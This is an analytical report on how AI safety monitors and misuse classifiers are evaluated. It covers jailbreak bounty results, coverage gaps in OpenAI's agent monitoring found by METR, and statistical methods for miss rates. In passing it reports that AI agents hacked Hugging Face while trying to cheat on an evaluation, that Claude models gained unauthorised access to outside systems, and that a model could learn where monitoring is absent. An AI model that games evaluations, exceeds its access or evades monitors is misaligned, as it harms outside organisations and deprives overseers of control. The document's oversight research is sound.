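To test its monitors under attack, Anthropic offered bounties to people who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Participants spent over 1,700 hours on the newest system and made 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack strategy works on more than five of the eight questions. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer does. Language models write the marking schemes and mark the answers.

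| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) |
| Two stages, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat each attempt as independent. Real attackers build on their earlier attempts, so the uncertainty is larger than the table shows. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. The newest system is probably more robust than the oldest, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series.

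These figures count successful strategies rather than measure miss rates, and an attacker can reuse one strategy on many requests. A strategy that worked on exactly five questions would not count. The time needed to find a strategy may better indicate how much protection a monitor gives. Red-teamers took 100 hours to find the one universal jailbreak (a strategy that works on all the questions) they found against the whole-exchange classifier, compared with an average of 27 hours for each of the four they found against the older system.

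The result also depends on who is attacking. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Evading the classifiers can make the model's answers worse, so some successful attacks are less dangerous than others. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack on the oldest design and to 32.3% under another.

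A rate measured on one model's traffic may not hold for later models. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block more borderline requests than for previous models, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses. The 0.05% rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be used to estimate how often those classifiers block harmless requests.

### Agreement with another classifier

Anthropic has also had Claude review its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

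On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model working from written instructions and can also make mistakes, so the 78% measures agreement between two monitors, and the true recall could be higher or lower.

Let *c* be the share of harmful conversations that the stronger classifier flags. Let *a* be the share of those that self-assessment also flags, and *b* the share it flags of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses. The true recall of self-assessment is

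$$t = ca + (1-c)b$$

Suppose every conversation the stronger classifier flags is harmful, so that *a* is 78%, and that it flags 80% of harmful conversations. Because *b* is unknown, the true recall could be from 62% to 82%. It would be near the bottom of that range if both monitors missed the same kinds of misuse, which is plausible for two language models.

False alarms by the stronger classifier could make self-assessment look worse than it is. If only half of that classifier's flags were correct, self-assessment could flag every real case and 56% of the false alarms, and score only 78%.

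The 1% figure has a similar problem if Zhang and colleagues measured it against the same classifier. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would then count as a false alarm, even though such conversations are the method's most useful discoveries. They evidently exist, because the researchers report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. To separate these discoveries from real false alarms, people would have to label a sample of the conversations on which the two monitors disagree.

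A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a system that blocked answers, but it can be acceptable for one that sorts conversations for review. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in 1,000, it would flag only about 7% of the conversations that self-assessment flagged. The priority score is therefore important because it lets reviewers start with the most urgent cases, where the two monitors agree more often.

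Developers who write the test items themselves know which ones are harmful, so they don't need a second monitor to label the items. In August 2025 Anthropic reported preliminary results on synthetic data for a classifier of nuclear weapons queries. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all items correctly. If every error was a miss, the 5.2% of harmful items it missed made up 3.8% of the test, so about 73% of the test items must have been harmful. Anthropic points out that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use.

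Zero false alarms in a small test is also weak evidence that a classifier's false alarm rate is low. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless queries has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 100.

### An image classifier in tests and in use

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its model card, which describes how the classifier works and how well it performs, has separate sections for offline evaluation on a prepared test set and online evaluation on images that users upload (OpenAI, 2026).

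According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card also explains why a classifier's precision on real traffic can differ greatly from its precision on a test set. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to it. A lower base rate alone can cause this difference, as the precision formula in the first section shows. A classifier with 85% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% has a precision of 99.4% if half the images show abuse, but about 15% if one upload in 1,000 does. A platform that planned its review team around the test-set figure would have far too few reviewers.

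Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports online results comparing OpenAI's new classifier with its existing tool. OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and the article adds that images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Neither result gives the classifier's recall. Both tools might find 90% of abusive images or only 50%, and OpenAI would have to check images that neither tool flagged to find out.

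Three companies that tested the classifier early reported figures that can't be compared. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material, which is a form of precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall on one category.

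Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate was 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups. If a tenth of the test images had this tag and recall on the rest averaged 87%, the pooled recall would be 84.4%, which would give a reader no reason to suspect a problem.

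Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be different in real traffic if the test images aren't typical, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They praise OpenAI for publishing the result and argue that other classifiers probably have similar gaps, which nobody can check because their developers publish no model cards. This praise isn't fully independent, because one of the writers, Camille François, belongs to ROOST, although the group figures are unfavorable to OpenAI. ROOST adds that the card reports weaker results on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested video.

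The card's table of contents has no section on red-teaming, and the law is a likely reason. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids red-teaming AI models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material. OpenAI has asked governments for legal protection for this kind of testing.

### Several tests of one monitoring system

OpenAI also monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and does red-teaming. The results of these tests shouldn't be averaged, because each test misses different problems.

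Recorded incidents are real, but they include only those that a person or system noticed. Suppose agents caused 100 incidents and the company found 60. A monitor that flagged all 60 and none of the other 40 would have 100% recall on the recorded incidents but 60% recall overall. Simulated attacks avoid this bias because the evaluators know about every attack they create. However, an invented attack may be easier or harder to spot than what a misbehaving model would do.

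Audits examine the monitor's real traffic, and checking a random sample of the items it passed can estimate how many it misses. But serious misbehaviour may be so rare that even a large sample contains none. Red-teaming tests the monitor against people who have studied it, and the results depend on their skill and access.

A system with several layers also needs an end-to-end figure. If each layer passes on only what it flags as suspicious, a harmful transcript reaches a person only when every layer flags it. With four layers that each flag 95% of the harmful transcripts they receive, about 81% would reach a person. A developer who published only the first layer's 95% would considerably overstate that share.

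Monitors also provide evidence about the models they watch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure alignment, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing. If a new model produces fewer flags than the last one, it may be better behaved, or the monitor may be worse at catching its bad behavior. Repeating tests with known attacks for each model helps distinguish these explanations.

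### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor was in use across "standard internal deployments". It reviewed interactions after a session ended, so detection was delayed at least until then. Coverage is the share of traffic that a monitor checks. OpenAI said at the time that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

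In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR describes a later three-week exercise that began on 21 July. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had access to OpenAI's code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system, but they studied it as it stood on and before 21 July.

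The table shows OpenAI's March figure beside METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the Responses API is an interface that lets software use OpenAI's models. "Eligible" traffic is the traffic OpenAI intended the monitor to check.

| Traffic counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coding-agent traffic | March 2026 | Under 0.1% outside coverage |
| Internal agents using the Responses API and models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Up to 21 July | 75% to 94% eligible |
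| The part of that traffic from internal Codex agents | Up to 21 July | 99.2% eligible |
| Eligible internal Codex traffic | May to July | About 10% probably unmonitored |

If the last two rows are right, the monitor missed about 11% of internal Codex traffic between May and July, over a hundred times the share OpenAI gave in March. The March figure could still be correct, because it covers a different period and may refer to intended coverage. METR's 10% is also very uncertain, because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. OpenAI's staff had found the cause of the missed traffic before the exercise and fixed it during the exercise.

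Even the widest row in the table leaves out some agents. METR excluded OpenAI's internal research service because it could not estimate how much traffic went through it. When the exercise began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of them between March and June. The monitor appeared to return errors on less than 0.2% of requests, so software failures explain little of the gap.

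The effect of a coverage gap depends on what share of the harmful actions fall in it. If a share *u* of them happen in unmonitored traffic and the monitor has recall *t* on the rest, the recall of the whole system is (1 − *u*)*t*. Suppose a tenth of the traffic is unmonitored and the monitor's recall is 90% on the rest. The system catches 81% of harmful actions if a tenth of them happen in the unmonitored traffic, but only 45% if half of them do.

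Harmful actions can cluster in evaluations, since developers often use them to see how far a model can go. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), they were trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A coverage figure for coding agents at work doesn't show whether any monitor was watching that evaluation, because it covers different traffic. METR investigated the incident separately, so its estimates in the table are not findings about the hack.

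Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic's figures for those safeguards in ordinary use therefore do not apply to these runs or to the 133 million contractor exchanges that The Next Web reported.

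Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. In August it discovered that the search had not covered a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The detection delay was therefore at least six months, and better recall on the first set would not have shortened it.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only modest evidence of high recall, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and a search that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16.

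### Proposals for fuller reports

A fellowship project at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined what companies publish about monitors that review their agents' actions afterwards. It found that outsiders could not judge how well such monitoring worked. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. The project ended before OpenAI published its October account.

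GovAI's five recommendations are for companies to:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that a company escalates, assuming attacks are as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic. If a company monitors 90% of outputs, sends 80% of monitored attacks to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90% of those, it escalates about 65% of attacks. GovAI asks companies to break down only the first figure by type of deployment. A company that also broke down the next three would come close to reporting miss rates for each regime, and the fourth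 figure would show whether it catches attacks in time to limit the damage.

This list does not include false alarms. A company could raise its second figure by sending almost everything to reviewers, who would then have less time for each case. This might lower the third figure, but only if the synthetic attacks reached reviewers mixed in with the usual number of false alarms. Reviewers would probably do better than usual if they knew they were looking at a test.

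Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, proposes "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test specific claims it makes about safety. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out six claims about monitoring, including that monitors run in every internal deployment context, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The proposal focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. It does not cover containment.

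Checking the first claim requires inside access because outsiders can't see traffic that a company hasn't counted. METR estimated coverage from code, documents and interviews, and even then it couldn't measure everything. Checking the second requires the kinds of test OpenAI lists, since the company's records may not contain a true rogue deployment.

Trust is a separate requirement because developers often build monitors from their own models, which may share the faults they are meant to catch. Trust matters less for detecting misuse by people than for detecting misbehaviour by models. When Claude assesses a conversation for misuse, it is mainly judging the user's behaviour. If developers used the same method to detect deception by Claude, Claude would be judging its own behaviour, so they could not use the 78% agreement on misuse to estimate how often the method worked.

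Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An embedded evaluator gets better information but still depends on the company for access and for permission to publish, so the public may not see that information.

### Reasons for withholding figures

Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic said it redacted parts of its May 2025 report on its stricter deployment safeguards because some details were proprietary, some could help people misuse its models, and some analyses were preliminary. Privacy also makes the numbers harder to check, because outsiders would need to relabel users' conversations.

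Some published details help attackers more than others. Thresholds and examples of missed attacks are directly useful to someone trying to evade a monitor. A miss rate for one regime is less useful, but attackers can still use it to find where the monitor is weakest. Google's researchers published nine error rates for each of their probes, including high miss rates on disguised requests, though these came from test sets, not live traffic. A developer worried about helping attackers could fix the weakness before publishing the old rate.

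If a developer publishes its coverage rate, a future model could read it in its training data and learn how much of its work goes unmonitored. This would matter most for a model already inclined to avoid its monitors, though a capable one might assume it was being watched anyway. A company-wide rate would also be less useful to such a model than a list of the unmonitored tools.

Other reasons for withholding results protect the company more than the public. Rodriguez and colleagues say that developers fear criticism and legal liability if they admit that a child-safety system misses some victims. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which the difficulty of evaluation and the legal limits on handling abuse images discourage anyone from publishing first. Shared benchmarks would reduce the disadvantage of going first, because a company's figures would appear beside its competitors'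 instead of alone. OpenAI's model card calls for independent benchmarks of this kind.

Companies have tried different ways of letting others check what they withhold. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest. Such a review may find omissions quickly, but the reviewer is a model made by the company whose report it is checking.

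METR's exercise at OpenAI produced a 61-page internal report. The leaders of METR and Redwood Research received a 38-page version redacted by OpenAI, and the public received a short summary. Under the agreement, OpenAI alone decided what was too sensitive to release, and METR had no independent right to describe what was removed, although it has had that right in some other projects. METR endorses each finding in the public version but has not checked OpenAI's statement that it has fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards. Readers would learn more, at little risk to security, if a developer listed every regime it had tested and marked which results it was withholding.

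## How to stratify a monitor evaluation

Before looking at any scores, a developer who wants to report a monitor's error rates by regime has to choose the regimes, decide what counts as a flag and fix the threshold. Otherwise, the scores can influence those choices.

### Define the regimes before scoring

Regimes should depend on facts the developer would know without the monitor, such as the date of a model release, the length or language of a prompt, or whether a red team sent it. Suppose two attack campaigns each send 100 harmful requests, on different days, and the monitor flags 90 requests from the first and 10 from the second. If the developer counts a day as an attack day only when the monitor raises at least 50 flags, only the first campaign enters the attack regime. The measured miss rate under attack is then 10%, but the true rate over both campaigns is 50%.

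A transition window lasts until the developer has retuned the monitor, which could take a day or several months. It therefore helps to divide the window in advance into shorter periods, such as the first day, the rest of the first week, and everything after that. In the sepsis example, the share of patients with an alert took about a month to level off, so a one-week window would have missed most of the rise. Attackers don't announce when a campaign starts, but investigators can often date it afterwards from the campaign's first message.

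Researchers who study change detection often leave out the transition period. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) computes detection and false-alarm rates without any window that contains data from both before and after a change, which gives clean rates for the two steady periods. A monitor evaluation should keep the items from the transition and report them in their own row, because they are the only evidence about how the monitor performs during it.

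An item can belong to several regimes at once, such as a disguised request in a long prompt during release week. Crossing every category quickly produces too many combinations. Four languages, three lengths, three sources and two periods make 72, which would require 21,600 harmful items at 300 per combination. A developer can instead choose a few main regimes, write down which one takes priority when two apply, and report results by language or length separately.

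A developer could choose regimes that make the monitor look better than it is. If a monitor misses 60 of 100 harmful requests in one language and 45 of 900 in all the others, a single regime for all languages has a miss rate of 10.5%, even though the rate in that one language is 60%. This is harder to do if the developer records dated regime definitions before scoring and publishes a row for every regime on the list. Letting an outsider add a regime or two would also help. Splits discovered after scoring are still worth investigating, but they need to be confirmed on fresh data before anyone treats them as findings.

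Blakely applied the same discipline to false alarms in the study of plant detectors. Blakely based the permitted rate on how often the detectors made a decision, but would have had to choose any threshold for adequate detection after seeing the results.

Separate rates are useful even though operators often don't know which regime they are in. An operator who can't tell routine traffic from shifted traffic can plan for the worse of the two rates. A drift alarm is only weak evidence of a shift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several alarms for 30 days on data with no drift. One common measure, the population stability index, went off nearly every day when it had fewer than about 200 samples. An operator who switched thresholds at each alarm would have done so needlessly.

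### Say what counts as a flag

Many monitors can allow an item, block it or refer it to a person, so the evaluator has to decide whether a referral counts as a flag. This decision can affect the results more than the choice of monitor does. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* scored one run, from 29 August 2026, both ways.

| Measure | Referrals and blocks count as flags | Only blocks count |
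|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| False-alarm rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |

The defence blocked 51 of 5,000 requests and referred 3,424, or 68.5%, to a person. Few services could review that many requests, and neither pair of rates shows how many were referred. In another run, a language model reviewed some of the referrals, and the defence blocked 1,543 requests and referred 1,932. If referrals count as flags, the two runs have identical error rates. A report should therefore give the share of items with each outcome as well as the error rates.

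It should also say how the evaluator counted late checks, empty replies and software errors.

### Freeze the threshold

The developer chooses the threshold on tuning data, records it, and applies it unchanged to every regime. Messages from the same campaign should not be split between the tuning data and the test data. Otherwise the test measures recognition of a campaign the developer has already seen, the problem that leaving out whole datasets is meant to avoid.

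Freezing a threshold in a settings file doesn't always fix the threshold a monitor uses. The audited defence's released code contained four different values for its referral threshold. The software also used different thresholds while it was warming up, and its rule for blocking high scores applied only to the first 48 requests. The defence blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred them when they came up again later. To catch this, a developer can log the threshold with every decision and repeat a few items at different points in the test.

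A developer may also want to know how well the monitor would work after retuning. That result belongs in a separate row because it describes the monitor after the transition window.

### Record five things in each regime

Each regime needs a miss rate, a false-alarm rate, a coverage figure, a detection delay and a reviewer load. Raw counts should accompany the rates so that readers can recompute them. The coverage figure has to come from production logs, because a test harness sends everything to the monitor.

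Averaging detection delay over only the changes that set off an alarm can make the alarm look better than it is. Suppose one alarm detects five of ten changes after an average of two hours, while another detects all ten after an average of six hours. The first looks better if we compare only the averages. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* averages the delay over detected changes but reports the number of undetected changes separately, which avoids this problem.

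Reviewer load should be reported in flags or hours per day, because the workload implied by a percentage depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. In Blakely's study, one detector scored every reading, while a neural detector gave about one score for every 20 readings. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first would raise about three false alarms a day and the neural detector about one a week.

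Any average over the regimes needs its weights beside it, since a pooled miss rate depends on each regime's share of the harmful items.

### How many harmful items a regime needs

Small regimes often produce perfect scores by luck. If the true miss rate is *m* and the test items are independent, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* harmful items is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

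$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Harmful items tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A monitor that catches all 20 harmful items in a test could still have a miss rate of about one in seven, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. When a monitor misses none of *n* items, this bound is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, so an evaluator needs about 300 harmful items to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. If the monitor misses one item, the same claim needs about 470.

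The usual formula for error bars fails here because its standard error, $\sqrt{m(1-m)/n}$, where *m* is the observed miss rate, is zero if the test finds no misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known answers. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which work better on small samples. For no misses in 20, a two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to 16.1%. Its upper limit is higher than the one-sided limit of 13.9% mainly because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so evaluators should state which kind they use.

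Some regimes will never have 300 harmful items, and critics of stratification can fairly say that their separate rates are mostly noise. Partial pooling is a compromise between separate rates and a single pooled one. It assumes that the regimes' miss rates vary around a common average, and moves each estimate towards that average by an amount that depends on how little data the regime has. Bowyer and colleagues use a model of this kind for groups of related questions. In its simplest form, with *x* misses among *n* items, the estimate is

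$$\hat m = \frac{x + d\,\mu}{n + d}$$

where μ is the average miss rate across regimes and *d* is the weight of that average, measured in items. A large *d* means that the regimes are similar. With μ at 10% and *d* at 20, one miss in five items gives an estimate of 12% instead of 20%. Sixty misses in 100 items give 52% instead of 60%, because the larger sample outweighs the average.

Partial pooling can hide the failure that stratification is meant to expose. Three misses in five items give an estimate of only 20%, which is far too low if the monitor really misses 60% of harmful items in that regime. A developer should therefore pool a regime only with similar ones, such as one type of disguised request with another, and print the raw count next to the estimate. Three or four regimes also provide little data for estimating *d*, so the report should show the result for several values of *d*.

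### Estimating misses in live traffic

In live traffic, nobody knows how many harmful items the monitor passed. The developer can estimate the number by having people check a random sample of the passed items. If they check 5% and find two harmful items, the developer can estimate that the monitor passed 2/0.05 = 40 in total.

The uncertainty is large. If each passed item had a 5% chance of being checked, the 95% interval for the number of missed items runs from 6 to 141. Suppose the monitor also caught 160 harmful items in the same period. The estimated miss rate is then 40/200, or 20%, but it could be from about 4% to 47%. Even if the sample contained no harmful items, the monitor could still have missed up to 58.

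Checking more items narrows the interval. Had the reviewers checked half the passed items and found 20 harmful ones, the estimate would again be 40, with an interval of 29 to 55. But this takes ten times the work, and even a 5% sample means 50,000 checks a day for a service that passes a million items daily.

A developer can reduce the work by sampling some items more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. If reviewers check half of the items just below the threshold and 1% of the rest, each miss in the first group counts as 2 and each miss in the second as 100. The second group is still essential because the injection detectors that Biswas tested gave most missed attacks scores near zero, so an audit of borderline items would have found few of them. But each miss found in that group adds 100 to the estimated total, so the estimate will vary a lot from week to week.

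Reviewers also miss some harmful items. If they recognise only 80% of those they see, an estimate of 40 harmful items should be raised to 50. Evaluators can measure the share that reviewers recognise by mixing known harmful items into the sample.

### Messages from the same campaign

All these calculations treat harmful items as independent, but messages from one attack campaign tend to resemble each other, and a monitor that misses one will probably miss the next. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If each campaign supplies *m* messages and the correlation between the monitor's results within a campaign is ρ, the design effect and the effective number of messages are

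$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

The correlation ρ is 1 if the monitor always catches or misses a campaign as a whole, and 0 if the result for one message doesn't help predict the results for the others. If a thousand messages come from ten campaigns, with 100 messages each, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The thousand messages then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. If the monitor caught all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be roughly 14%, instead of the 0.3% calculated from the raw count.

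More messages from the same campaigns add little information. Ten thousand messages from those ten campaigns would be about as informative as 20 independent messages, while a thousand messages from 100 campaigns would be about as informative as 182. A red team with a fixed budget should therefore usually try more kinds of attack instead of sending more copies of each.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. Across samples of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when the problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template samples contained the true score only 51% of the time.

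The correlation varies widely, so a developer has to estimate it. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between problems from the same template, but only about 0.03 between coding tasks from the same software project. Widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from other data brought their coverage to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates within the test set, another common method, reached only 85% coverage with ten templates, because it is hard to estimate from so few how much templates differ. A developer could estimate the correlation from last year's campaigns.

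Clustering sometimes makes little difference. The 5,000 records in the prompt-injection audit contain at most 1,286 independent groups of texts, but resampling whole groups widened the interval for the false-alarm rate only from 10.2–13.4% to 9.6–13.9%.

Developers who can suspend accounts should also report how many campaigns the monitor missed entirely. One flag among 100 messages may be enough to expose the attacker. In that case, a monitor that catches 10% of the messages in every campaign may be more useful than one that catches every message in half of them and none in the rest.

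### Testing whether misses cluster in time

A monitor can have an acceptable miss rate over a whole test and still fail for hours at a stretch. Bank risk models can have a similar problem. A bank forecasts a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. With a good model, losses should exceed the forecast about that often, and the days when they do should not be clustered.

Since 1998, regulators had counted the days, out of 250 trading days, on which a bank's losses exceeded its risk model's estimate, and had treated four or fewer as acceptable. Campbell (2005) pointed out in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* that this count ignores timing. Large unexpected losses in close succession can damage a bank more than a somewhat larger number spread over the year, and they suggest that the model reacts too slowly when the market changes.

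*Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) sets out a framework for testing both the number of failures and their independence. The independence test checks whether a failure is more likely just after another failure. To apply it to a monitor, an evaluator puts the labelled harmful items in time order, marks each as caught or missed, and counts the four kinds of consecutive pair. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 pairs and a miss rate of 5%.

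| Previous item | Next item caught | Next item missed | Miss rate for the next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 920 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Missed | 30 | 20 | 40.0% |

Of the 50 items that follow a miss, 20 are also misses. If misses were independent, we would expect about 2.5, or 5% of the 50.

The test compares two explanations of the record. One has a single miss rate, $p$, for every item. The other has separate rates, $p_C$ after a catch and $p_M$ after a miss. Here $p$ = 50/1,000, $p_C$ = 30/950 and $p_M$ = 20/50. The logarithm of the probability of the record under each explanation is

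$$\ln L_1 = 950\ln(1-p) + 50\ln p = -198.5$$

$$\ln L_2 = 920\ln(1-p_C) + 30\ln p_C + 30\ln(1-p_M) + 20\ln p_M = -166.8$$

The test statistic is twice the difference, or about 63. If misses were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time in a large sample, so chance is a very poor explanation for this clustering.

The 3.84 cutoff is an approximation that works best when the expected counts in all cells of the table are reasonably large, and one here is only 2.5. Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the same table is about 136. Wallis (2001) recast these tests in Pearson's form and considered their exact distributions in small samples. An evaluator can also shuffle the order of the items thousands of times and count how often a shuffle produces at least as many consecutive misses. The choice of method could change the result when the statistic is near 4, but it hardly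 matters at 63.

A significant result can have more than one cause. The monitor may have gone through an undocumented transition, or one campaign may have sent 20 similar messages in a row. The dates and sources of the clustered misses should distinguish these explanations. If the misses coincide with an event the developer overlooked, the next evaluation can include that event as a regime.

Daily cycles are another possible cause. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found that Christoffersen's test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular pattern. AI traffic also varies with the time of day, so an evaluator should compare each miss with others from the same hours.

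A non-significant result is weak evidence that misses are independent. The test compares only neighbouring items, so it can overlook a weak campaign whose messages alternate with easy ones. It can also lack power. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated seven inaccurate bank models and applied a joint test of the failure rate and clustering. The joint test rejected one model 91.6% of the time but another only 6.7%.

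The test also needs a label for every harmful item in the sequence. A 5% audit leaves out most of the misses, so the items on either side of a gap look consecutive when they are not. The method therefore suits recorded incidents and red-team exercises better than ordinary live traffic.

### Attackers who adapt

A monitor has no fixed miss rate under attack, because attackers adapt their methods to it. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23.0% for one monitor on one set of tasks, depending on the simulated attacks they used.

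The row for the attack regime should state who attacked the monitor, for how long, and what feedback they received. If the evaluator tried several attack methods, they should report each result separately, because averaging would make the monitor look better whenever they added a weak attack. They should also date each result, since a rate measured before a new jailbreak became public may no longer hold.

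### Judging by the worst regime or by expected cost

Separate rates don't settle which monitor to use. One approach judges each monitor by its worst regime. Another adds up the expected cost of its errors, taking into account how often each regime occurs. If regime *r* has a share $q_r$ of the traffic, a base rate $\pi_r$, a miss rate $m_r$ and a false-alarm rate $f_r$, the expected cost per item is

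$$C = \sum_r q_r\left[\pi_r m_r L_r + (1-\pi_r) f_r K_r\right]$$

where $L_r$ is the cost of a miss and $K_r$ is the cost of a false alarm. Guerin and colleagues use a similar approach for self-driving vehicles. They measure how much hazard a monitor removes, how much remains, and how much useful work the vehicle loses to unnecessary interventions, and weight each situation by its likelihood.

The two criteria can favour different monitors. In the first section's example, Monitor A caught 95% of harmful items in routine use and 40% in transition, while Monitor B caught 90% and 70%. B does better in the worst regime, which is transition for both monitors. If every miss does the same harm and false alarms are equal, A has the lower expected harm when less than one seventh of the harmful items occur in transition. If a miss in transition does three times as much harm, that threshold falls to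 one nineteenth.

Expected cost can also reveal that a monitor isn't worth running. With one regime and the same costs throughout, a monitor pays for itself only if its false-alarm rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{\pi t L}{(1-\pi) K}$$

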